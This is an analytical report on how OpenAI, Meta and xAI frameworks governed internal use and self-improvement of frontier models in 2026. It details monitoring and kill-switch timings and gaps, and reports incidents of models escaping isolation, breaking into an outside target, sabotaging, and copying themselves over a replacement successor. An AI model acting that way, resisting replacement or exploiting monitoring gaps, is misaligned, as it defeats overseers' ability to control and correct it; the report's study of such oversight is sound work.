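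OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August and updated it on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The table draws on both accounts and includes the pause that followed in September.

| What OpenAI paused | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with possible internet access | From early July | Work resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
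| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | Resumed as each workload moved to a stricter environment; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | OpenAI described the hold as temporary |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed with two additional layers of isolation |

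Throughout August, some of Astra's training and evaluation continued because it already met the new requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the stricter environments first, which was sensible because that work was needed to end the pause.

In the new monitoring, classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it generates. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity appearing. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone followed the procedure.

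OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power used to run the models rather than train them. That is a substantial increase, but some coverage wrongly implied that monitoring takes a fifth of all OpenAI's computing.

### From designation to release

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after its first warning. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can develop attacks from known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert assessments, it also built working attacks against a hardened browser and operating system.

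The same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests designed to trick it into hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident, with security infrastructure nearby as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

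These results are a good sign, but they are stronger evidence for release than for unrestricted internal use. Refusing hackers' requests does little to make a model safe for staff to use on OpenAI's own code. The bait test is more relevant, but OpenAI built it around a known failure. A model could pass it and still misbehave in a situation that nobody thought to test, and the long-running model in July had also passed its evaluations.

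OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. By the autumn, customers were using the model under the name GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the standards that safeguards and security would have to meet. OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra at any point in August. Some training and evaluation continued, and OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of" Astra's development. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying releases or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

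The dates also suggest that OpenAI did not pause training because Astra had reached the Critical level. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a response to the Hugging Face incident, and if it began in July, as Condon reported, it started before anyone had found that Astra might be Critical. The largest run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, was already going again four days before OpenAI officially designated Astra as Critical.

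On the other hand, OpenAI began pausing work as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, although a narrow reading of the framework would have let it wait for the formal designation. It also paused internal activities, which the halt clause does not mention. Its condition for resuming work was stricter than the halt clause, because writing down better security requirements was not enough and each workload had to meet them first.

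OpenAI probably complied with its framework, but largely because the halt clause requires so little. The company had started defining stronger security requirements after the July incident. If those counted as the required standards, the halt could have ended on the day it began. OpenAI would then only have had to meet the separate requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk during development, which allows work to continue wherever OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient. That is roughly what happened in August, so "conditional continuation" describes it more accurately than "halt."

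That policy may be reasonable for a model that can break into well-protected systems. Such a model is dangerous mainly if it escapes or someone misuses it, and better isolation reduces both risks. Isolation does much less to reduce the risk from an automated researcher, which could design a more capable successor inside a secure cluster.

### A second pause in September

On 20 September, an agent training on a search task got through a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI still took about two and a half hours to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch had failed.

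OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Accounts of when and why the pause began differ slightly. Condon reported for the Associated Press on 26 September that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI later attributed the pause to the escape of 20 September and dated it from that day.

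OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and expected to have to pause again. The pause covered the most capable models as a group, so OpenAI could not avoid it by switching to a successor. In that respect, it was closer to a halt at Critical than anything OpenAI did in August. But OpenAI announced a pause only in training and testing, so employees could still use models that had already passed their reviews to help with research for all 11 days.

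The pause seems to have led OpenAI to ask for more evidence before training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

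### The November rules for internal use

*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's post of 18 November, sets out three stages and requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. At the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in environments cut off from the internet, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. At the internal stage, employees use a model for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI recognises this as a major change in risk.

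Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay earlier work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave on realistic tasks. During training, OpenAI also checks whether a model that cheats writes down its intention to do so, because that makes it easier to monitor.

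Once staff have access, several other safeguards apply:

- Classifiers block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, in the same configuration that customers get.
- Employees using Codex must, as a rule, turn on Auto-Review, which sends potentially risky actions back to them for a decision.
- OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models, looking especially for attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information to unauthorised places.

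Kwon and Casper raise the concern that companies may use internal versions of their models without the usual safeguards. The shared classifiers address only part of this concern, because OpenAI applies them when a model enters ordinary internal use, and by then researchers may already be running less restricted versions in isolation.

OpenAI built Control Room, which appeared on its *Safety* news page on 9 November, to stop models. It cuts off the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. The stop takes place in the systems that run the models, so it does not depend on researchers building an off switch into their own code. It also works if Control Room itself fails. This is a direct improvement on September, but research can involve a great many agents at once. OpenAI mentions using 10,000 together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations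 of fluid flow. If 10,000 agents run for 35 seconds, their combined running time is about four days.

OpenAI tightened its monitoring in 2026. In March, its system for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended (IT Brief UK, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). By August, OpenAI was aiming for alerts within half an hour, and by November it could shut down research workloads in under a minute. The shutdown time applies only to the research stage, and OpenAI gives no equivalent for models that staff use outside isolation.

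The November rules go further on internal use than the Preparedness Framework does, but they are mostly about whether a model behaves well. A well-behaved model that can do the work of the whole research staff would pass the alignment tests, and the rules don't limit how much it may speed up AI research.

They also don't specify how much a model can do before it reaches the internal stage. The research stage includes use as well as training and testing, so researchers could have model M, the hypothetical automated researcher, run experiments for its successor N inside the isolated clusters, under close monitoring. M would not first have to pass the tests for ordinary internal use, because nobody would be using it outside isolation. If OpenAI treated M as it treated Astra, it would pause the projects that lacked adequate security and let M work on N in the others.

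The Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee oversee these decisions, much as they do under the Preparedness Framework. It is less clear who does the underlying assessment. The disputed report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is not good evidence that the work has stopped. But in 2026, whether OpenAI had to pause depended on capability evaluations, so the company should at least say publicly who is now responsible for them.

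In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their evaluations could help establish whether the November rules work in practice. The announcement's description of their work does not include checking OpenAI's capability ratings.

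### How OpenAI has rated self-improvement

OpenAI has not applied its Critical rules to self-improvement. Astra was the first model it designated Critical in any category, so no earlier model had reached that level for self-improvement. OpenAI also did not give self-improvement as the reason for any of the 2026 pauses. The closest it came was in August, when it said "rapid progress in our internal research" made better safeguards more urgent.

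OpenAI based its earlier ratings on sets of test tasks. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, it concluded that the model had not reached even High. The tests included reproducing published machine-learning research and solving technical problems that had each delayed an OpenAI project by at least a day. These tasks test relevant skills, and the second kind is well chosen because OpenAI's own researchers had found the problems hard. But High concerns how much a model helps every researcher, which a test of the model working alone measures only indirectly. Such tests are even less suited to detecting Critical, since one of its indicators is the pace of progress across the company.

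OpenAI's September figure of three days' work by agents for every human day is more direct evidence. Taken at face value, it means four times as much research labour as the humans would supply alone. The resulting acceleration is probably well short of the fivefold acceleration in the lagging indicator, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and extra labour is less useful when people and agents are queuing for the same chips. If progress grows with the square root of labour, for example, four times the labour only doubles the pace.

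The Navier–Stokes work might meet the other indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", because a system that solves a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for generations is superhuman at some kind of research. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the indicator concerns AI research, which requires choosing and running experiments as well as proving things, and that 10,000 agents are not "an agent". The second reply is weaker, because if a team of agents can automate AI research, it hardly matters that no single agent could do so alone.

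### Seven times faster at what?

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published on 22 November, seems at first to be a better way to tell whether the lagging indicator has been met. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.0 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss to 0.9 reduces the perplexity to about 2.5.

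OpenAI tested its base models on code of its own that the models had not seen. The table shows the sevenfold figure that METR calculated from the results next to the lagging indicator.

| | Lagging indicator for Critical | METR's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| What has to get faster | Generational improvements in models | The fall in prediction error |
| Increase in speed | Fivefold | About sevenfold |
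| Compared with | 2024 | 2022 through 2025 |
| For how long | "Several months" | Since early 2026 |
| Cause | The model being rated | Any cause |

A model's general ability can improve much more than its loss on this test does. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, the step from o1 to o3, came largely from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. A similar improvement today might barely affect the base model's loss. Conversely, if OpenAI started training on more code that resembled its own, loss on this test would fall faster than the models' general ability rose.

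The causes are also hard to separate. Loss falls when a company buys more chips, finds better training methods or improves its data, whether people or AI agents do the work. More chips alone are unlikely to explain a change this large. In a simple scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing reduces loss by a roughly fixed percentage. If tenfold growth each year accounted for the earlier trend, a sevenfold faster fall would require seven such increases every year, or growth by a factor of ten million. METR pointed out that standard scaling laws would, if anything, suggest a slowdown.

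OpenAI's methods or data have therefore probably improved a great deal. AI agents may well be responsible for much of that improvement, given how much of the company's research they do, but the loss record cannot show how much. OpenAI could find out more than any outsider, because it knows how much computing each training run used and could have some teams work without the newest models for a few weeks and compare their progress. METR's figure does not prove that OpenAI has reached the Critical level, but it is a good reason to run that comparison and publish the result.

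### An automated researcher and shared limits

OpenAI is deliberately trying to build an automated AI researcher. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki listed this as one of the company's three main aims in a note about its future, TechRadar reported, and OpenAI repeated the aim in September. By contrast, OpenAI did not set out to build a model that was Critical in cybersecurity, although it could have expected one as its models got better at coding.

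OpenAI could pursue this aim and still keep its promise to halt at Critical, by building the researcher, halting, and continuing once it had suitable safeguards. But the halt would come just when the model became most useful to OpenAI, and the same leaders would decide whether the model qualified. OpenAI quickly announced that Astra might have reached Critical. A similar announcement about self-improvement would be harder to make, because it could mean giving up the company's main research advantage, at least for a while.

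OpenAI argues that companies should not have to make this choice alone. In a September policy post, it called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and relayed Pachocki's view that the rise of machine intelligence, including possible recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

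They suggested perplexity as the common measure, and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Like the time-horizon limit proposed on LessWrong, perplexity can be measured before staff use the model, and even during pretraining. But it would miss any gains from reinforcement learning or from running thousands of agents together, and both matter a great deal for research. To make their scores comparable, companies would also need to test their models on the same text and correct for differences in how they divide it into tokens.

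Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a better starting point than a raw score because it addresses the danger of an automated researcher introducing flaws into its successors without anyone noticing. It also gives companies a reason to keep their models' reasoning readable. But it would not stop a model that people can monitor well from advancing research faster than safety work can keep up.

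The proposal is still far from an enforceable rule. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A capability limit would also need a rule for models that have already crossed it. If a company trained such a model before anyone measured its capability, a ban on training anything more capable would still let its staff use the finished model.

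## Meta's change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Like OpenAI, Meta calls its highest threshold Critical. In February 2025 it promised to stop developing any model that reached that level. In April 2026 it replaced the promise with a rule that lets development continue under safeguards. The revision also covers automated AI research for the first time and counts use by Meta's own staff as deployment. Read literally, that definition gives Meta a stricter rule on internal use than OpenAI has, but Meta's published risk assessments give little sign that the company reads it that way.

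### What "Stop" meant in 2025

Meta (2025) published its first framework, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It is labelled "version 1.1", although Meta's later change log lists only one version for 2025. The table compares the 2025 framework's three levels with those of the 2026 version.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development"; only a few experts have access | "Develop with Mitigations"; tighter control of access to the weights |
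| High | "Do not release"; only a core research team has access | "Deploy with mitigations"; tighter control of access to the weights |
| Moderate | "Release" | "Deploy" |

In the 2025 version, a model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk in the setting where it planned to deploy the model. A threat scenario describes a way to cause a catastrophe, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. If a model was Critical, Meta would pause development, apply what mitigations it could, and investigate whether any other barriers would prevent the scenario from leading to the catastrophe.

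The pause could end in two ways. If Meta found another barrier, it would add a new threat scenario to the framework and reassess the model, which could then drop to High. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had "identified" adequate mitigations. As with OpenAI's "specified" safeguards, identifying a mitigation is much easier than putting it into operation. So "Stop development" made a halt the default, but the halt could be temporary.

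The access limits did more to restrict internal use. They would have kept a High or Critical model away from most of Meta's engineers. They would have done less to restrict the use of an automated researcher, because a core research team is the group that would use one, and a few people can run thousands of copies.

Meta's 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta mentioned automated AI research once, as an ability that testers should take into account because it might help someone enhance a model's other capabilities. If a model could do all of Meta's research but posed no unusual danger in those two areas, Meta would have rated it Moderate and could have released it.

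### "Uniquely enable" becomes "substantially contribute"

In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique of the first version, the Center for AI Policy questioned whether a model would still count as "uniquely" enabling a scenario if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Meta's glossary made this problem worse by requiring that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If three companies each had a model that could help build the same weapon, none would be uniquely enabling. The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have every capability the scenario required, so one that solved only the hardest step would not cross the threshold.

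The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026, fixes much of this. A model now reaches High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means only that it would be a "material factor". All three rival models would qualify.

Meta also fixed a related problem in its criteria for which catastrophes to cover. In 2025, Meta covered an outcome only if it was impossible with existing tools, so a competitor's careless release could have been a reason to drop that outcome. Meta's baseline is now what people could do without general-purpose AI. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, by contrast, allows weaker safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model.

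A model can reach Critical by either of two routes:

- Its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for example during training or while engineers build tools around it.
- Its deployment could uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed setting. This includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot put bounds on.

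The first route is new and matters most for self-improvement, where the harm can begin long before release. The second keeps the word "uniquely" and a weakness of the old definition, since the rating still depends on the setting Meta proposes. If Meta can't make an open release safe, it can propose to keep the model inside the company, where outsiders can't misuse it, and the model may no longer count as Critical. That is sensible for a model that could help design weapons, but it would keep an automated researcher where it could do most to speed up AI development.

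### How much weaker the new response is

In 2025, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate the risk from a Critical model, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". In 2026, Meta kept the sentence but deleted the words "stop development and". Under the new table, Meta may deploy a Critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate. It may develop one if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a term Meta does not define.

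The explanation below the table sets a much higher standard. In it, Meta commits to continuing development only once it has completed its risk assessments and has safeguards that are "defined, implemented and validated" to reduce the risk to Moderate or lower. Meta adds that the necessary limits on access to the weights are "functionally incompatible with continued active development". These commitments amount to a halt, which is better than the one in 2025 because it would last until the safeguards worked.

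It therefore matters which passage governs, and Meta doesn't say. The change log supports the stricter reading, since it describes every threshold as permitting progress once validated mitigations have reduced the risk to Moderate or lower. But Meta also removed the word "stop", which it had little reason to do if it meant to keep requiring a halt.

Two other changes clearly weaken the response. Meta has replaced the limit to a few experts with promised "heightened access controls" on the weights, which would not necessarily stop an engineer from using the model through an internal tool. Meta also wrote in 2025 that it would weigh benefits against risks for models below Critical. It now plans to weigh them without that restriction, so the expected benefits of a Critical model could influence what risk Meta considers acceptable.

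In a post of 8 April, Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said it wanted its protections to keep pace with more capable AI. It cited the wider range of risks, stronger deployment decisions and new public reports. These are real improvements, but they do not explain why Meta removed "stop". Meta promises in the framework to justify each change in its log, but the entry for this one describes the new wording without giving a reason. Meta could reasonably argue that more models will reach the lower threshold, and that stopping work on all of them would be disproportionate.

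### From a two-hour task to a senior engineer's job

Meta's largest addition in 2026 is a risk domain called Loss of Control, a term it uses much as OpenAI does. Meta focuses on two mechanisms that keep people in control, evaluating a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, and doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow if control were lost. Self-improvement is treated as a threat to evaluation. In Meta's scenario, AI development speeds up until new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the organisation can evaluate them.

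Suppose that a full evaluation takes six weeks, and that automated researchers have cut the time to build a new model from 20 weeks to four. By the time Meta finishes evaluating one model, it has completed a second and is halfway through a third. If staff use each model in their research as soon as it is ready, they will have built the second and third with help from a model that Meta had not finished testing.

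Unlike OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement, Meta's scenario depends on the pace of progress relative to evaluation, so rapid progress is acceptable as long as evaluation keeps up. This is arguably the better target, but it also gives Meta a way to avoid triggering the scenario, because AI can speed up evaluation too, a possibility Meta raised in its first risk report under the new framework. If an automated researcher writes and grades the tests for its successor, evaluation may appear to keep pace while depending on a model that could be mistaken or compromised.

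Meta assesses a model against this scenario in up to three steps:

1. A capability checkpoint tests whether the model can "autonomously and consistently" complete software tasks that take a professional at least two hours. A model that passes none of the Loss of Control checkpoints is Moderate or lower and needs no specific mitigations.
2. An enhanced evaluation tests whether the model can complete research tasks representative of a senior research engineer's work on AI at Meta, "and/or" whether AI progress is accelerating substantially compared with historical rates.
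3. If Meta concludes that the model would substantially contribute to the scenario, it uses further threat modelling and safety cases to decide between High and Critical.

The two-hour checkpoint is low compared with the 14-hour time horizon that METR measured in early 2026, but a low checkpoint is fine if reaching it leads to more testing.

The senior engineer test falls between OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and Meta can run it before anyone uses the model for research.

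The other half of step two involves waiting to see whether progress speeds up. Meta suggests measuring this by how quickly a model saturates benchmarks, meaning that its scores leave little room for improvement. In each of several key domains, such as mathematical reasoning and work as an agent, the model must saturate at least two of the latest benchmarks released in an 18-month period, each within six months of its publication.

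This test is easier for outsiders to check than OpenAI's "generational improvement", but it could be slow. If the two newest benchmarks in a domain came out a year apart, and models saturated each in six months, the pattern would be complete only 18 months after the first benchmark appeared. The result also depends on how hard the designers made each benchmark. And because Meta tests only its own model, it could miss an acceleration led by competitors. If their models saturated a benchmark in four months and Meta's took eight, Meta's model would not meet the criterion.

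Meta gives no specific criterion for step three. By its general definitions, a model is High if its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario and Critical if its continued development could. That distinction works for a model that might help make a pathogen, but it works badly for an automated researcher, because the same acceleration could fall under either level. If staff use model M to build a successor, N, the danger comes from using M, which suggests High. If they use M to improve M itself, the danger comes from developing M, which suggests Critical.

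### Staff use as a form of deployment

Meta defines deployment as the ways in which it may "deploy, release, or give access to" its models. The first of the five ways it lists is internal deployment, which covers models available only to Meta personnel. The 2025 definition of release also included internal deployment, but that year's rule for High models banned releasing them "externally". The 2026 rule for High models omits "externally" and requires Meta to validate safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower before it proceeds with "deployment".

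Taken together, these passages forbid Meta's staff from using an automated researcher rated High until the safeguards work. Meta's account of the risk supports this reading. Meta expects misuse to come mostly from models that outsiders can reach, but says that loss of control may be about as likely with any type of deployment, "including internal deployment".

However, Meta says in the same definition that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment, and it does not list the ones that apply to internal deployment. Meta promises a preliminary assessment before it tries out a more capable model on a small share of its product users, but it makes no equivalent promise for trials on its employees. It requires public preparedness reports, which explain a model's risk ratings, only for releases outside the company, although the reports must include evidence from any earlier internal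 deployment.

The word "exclusively" in the definition of internal deployment leaves out models that customers can also use, the gap that Charnock and colleagues criticised. A company that released a model could assess the risk from customers' use of it and never separately assess how its own researchers use it.

The framework applies only to "Frontier AI", which means a highly capable general-purpose model "that we are developing for deployment". Deployment includes internal deployment, so the framework covers a model built solely for Meta's researchers but not an experimental model that nobody plans to use. If researchers found such an experimental model useful and began working with it, the framework ought to apply, but someone would have to notice that the model's purpose had changed.

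In addition, either Meta must have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model, or the model must be likely to do one of three things in a risk domain: exceed Meta's existing models, exceed the most advanced models, or at least match a model Meta has already found dangerous. This is broader than the 2025 definition, which covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones. Under that definition, a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could have kept all its models outside the framework indefinitely.

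### The internal-use risk report

Meta also promises to assess regularly whether internal use of its frontier models could lead to catastrophe. It will summarise these assessments in an internal-use risk report, based mainly on monitoring and on evaluations designed for the dangers of internal deployment. If Meta identifies an "unprecedentedly rapid increase" in relevant capabilities, it will send an update sooner.

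Meta promises to send the report to "relevant authorities" only "as appropriate", and not to the public. The report resembles the summary of internal risks that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send to the state, so the promise may add little. But it is the only part of Meta's framework devoted entirely to internal use. An authority that received the report could learn that Meta's models were speeding up the company's research before Meta released any of them.

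The reporting duty requires Meta only to provide information. Meta sets no threshold for the report and does not commit to restricting internal use if the assessment is unfavorable. To restrict that use, the authorities would have to rely on the deployment rule, whose scope is uncertain.

### Three models, all "moderate or lower"

Between April and July 2026, Meta published preparedness reports on three versions of Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. It gave all three the lowest Loss of Control rating.

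| | Muse Spark | Muse Spark Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 28 April | 3 June | 9 July |
| Setting Meta focused on | Chat | Chat | Programming interface for outside developers |
| Coding tasks of over an hour (threshold about 50%) | 42.9% | Not reported | 57% |
| Research tasks on which the model beat the best human result | 5 of 20 | Not reported | 7 of 20 |
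| Loss of Control rating | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

The first of these, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, used coding tasks that take a person over an hour, although the framework specifies two hours. The shorter tasks made the threshold easier to reach, but Muse Spark still did not reach it. Meta also entered the model in 30 past machine-learning competitions, where it won medals 15.8% of the time, well below the 60% threshold. Muse Spark had 24 hours for each competition but stopped after about four on average, whereas a good researcher would have kept working. Meta's conclusion that the model could not automate AI research seems sound.

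The evidence on behaviour was less reassuring. Meta's framework gives an illustrative limit of 50% on Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether a model acting as an agent takes harmful actions to pursue its goal or avoid being replaced. Muse Spark passed, though it took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took none. The limit is very lenient for a model that might one day edit Meta's training code.

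Meta also published results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. In a simulated research setting, Muse Spark carried out several short acts of sabotage when explicitly instructed to, by training another model to behave maliciously. In other tests, it was strongly prompted to achieve an assigned goal and learned that a successor with different goals would replace it. It often responded by copying itself over the successor. Meta judged these testing methods too immature to influence its rating. The scenarios were artificial, but they resemble what could go wrong when a company uses a model to build the next one, and Meta deserves credit for publishing the results.

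Meta's report on the second model, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), contains the clearest evidence of how the company reads its own framework. Contemplating coordinates several agents and spends longer on each problem than the original, so it might well be better at research. Meta ruled out the acceleration scenario for this deployment because users could reach the model only through a chat interface. Meta was therefore rating the product, although the scenario is about development inside the company. The chat interface does not limit Meta's staff, who could in principle connect the same system to code and computing clusters.

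Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records that Muse Spark 1.1 was the first model to pass one of the coding checkpoints. It solved 24 of 42 tasks at least once, and Meta moved on to enhanced evaluations. On a set of 20 research problems taken from published papers, the model scored 0.77, where 1 means matching the best human results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.84. Meta decided that Muse Spark 1.1 could not reliably sustain research work over long periods.

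That is probably right, but these were not quite the tests in the framework. In assessing this threat, Meta did not report how the model did on tasks drawn from its own engineers' work or apply the benchmark-saturation test. It centred the assessment on the programming interface, which it treated as a conservative upper bound on the risk across its products. Internal use may carry more risk than the interface, because Meta's researchers have a "helpful-only" version for testing and staff could give a model more access than any customer gets.

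None of the three assessments of acceleration describes how much research Meta's staff already do with these models, or how much faster they work as a result. OpenAI at least published a figure for its agents' share of the work. Meta's ratings also became outdated quickly. On 12 October, Meta released the Muse Wonder series, which it called its most capable models and promoted for their work as agents (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). On 9 November, it released Muse Ember, a cheap model for jobs such as coding subtasks (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). A company could run many such agents at once, which the two-hour checkpoint does not account for.

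### An escape that the rating did not cover

On 5 August, less than a month after the Muse Spark 1.1 report, Meta disclosed that the model had reached the public internet during tests of its hacking ability and broken into an outside target. Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and questioned the company's safeguards for internal deployment, its containment and its detection of anomalies. The office also asked who authorises tests with reduced safety guardrails.

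The incident closely resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, and it exposed the same gap in rules that cover only release or ordinary internal use. Meta could not have predicted the escape from its Loss of Control rating, because it lists loss of containment only as an "emerging" outcome that it does not yet know how to rate rigorously. A model could therefore break out of a test environment and still be rated Moderate for Loss of Control. Meta promised to update a model's preparedness report promptly after a major incident, and a break-in at another organisation would surely qualify.

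### Model M under Meta's rules

Suppose model M belongs to Meta and poses no unusual danger in hacking or weapons. The table shows what Meta could do with it before any new safeguards were ready.

| Rules and M's level | Releasing M | Training M further | Staff using M for research | Using M to build N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 framework | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2026 framework, High | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if the deployment rule covers staff | Forbidden if the deployment rule covers staff |
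| 2026 framework, Critical | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless "acceptable" risk is enough | Forbidden if the deployment rule covers staff | Forbidden if the deployment rule covers staff |

The 2026 framework handles M much better than the 2025 version, which would not have covered it. M would pass both the two-hour checkpoint and the senior engineer test. Meta would then have to decide whether M could speed up development so much that evaluation fell behind. It could still rate M Moderate if it believed its evaluators would keep up, perhaps with M's help.

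If Meta rated M High and applied the deployment rule to staff, it would need a safeguard that reduced the risk to Moderate. Meta trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about biological weapons, but training M to refuse AI research would defeat the purpose of building it. Monitoring might catch sabotage but would not slow M down. The near-term measures that Meta lists for this domain include better detection, safety cases and tracking how much automated research speeds up progress, all of which would help Meta notice the problem. Meta's framework does not include a more direct solution, which would be a rule that no model may work on its successor until evaluators have finished testing that model.

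Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, whom the Chief AI Officer supervises, would make these decisions. They assign a model's risk level, and deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The board oversees compliance. Employees who believe Meta has broken the framework will be able to report it anonymously, but their reports will go to the same two executives and an internal governance team.

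If those executives decided that the deployment rule protected only outsiders, M could start building N immediately. It could finish while Meta was still preparing the safety case to determine whether M was High or Critical.

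## xAI's four framework texts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 and full versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. None of them sets a threshold for AI self-improvement. xAI has changed what it promises about internal use in every version. Its latest promise, to develop or use a model only if the risks are acceptable, is the broadest, but xAI does not define "acceptable".

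| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement threshold | None | None | None | None |
| What unacceptable risk should stop | Deployment | "System deployment" | "System deployment" | Development, marketing and use |
| Internal use | Safeguards before "broad" internal deployment | No mention | Review before "extensive rollout" | Only the general word "use" |
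| Numerical criteria | Examples only | Two | Two | None |
| Plan to measure how much of xAI's code its models write | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shutting down a dangerous system | xAI "would" | xAI "may" | xAI "may" | xAI "may" |

### A draft for models that did not exist yet

xAI's February draft covered only future models "not currently in development". xAI promised an updated version within three months but took six. It later disclosed that Grok 4 had begun training around September 2024 and Grok 4.1 around May 2025, so the draft could not have applied to Grok 4. The draft could have applied to Grok 4.1, but xAI had replaced it by the time it released that model in November 2025. The draft therefore probably never governed the release of a flagship model.

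It contained the clearest condition on internal use that xAI has written. To prevent loss of control, xAI intended to build in "adequate safeguards prior to broad internal or external deployment". It added that safeguards were adequate only if Grok's benchmark results fell within certain thresholds. Together, these statements meant that Grok had to pass benchmark tests before most of xAI's staff could use it. But xAI had not chosen the thresholds, and wrote a placeholder for each one, such as "X%", with an example in brackets.

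One proposed test measured whether Grok valued "fitness", which xAI described as propagating AIs similar to itself. The test would have suited a model that builds its own successor, since a model that valued fitness might try to pass its goals on to the next one. xAI suggested a limit on how strongly Grok's preferences could correlate with fitness, but the test does not appear in any later version.

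### What one lie in two measures

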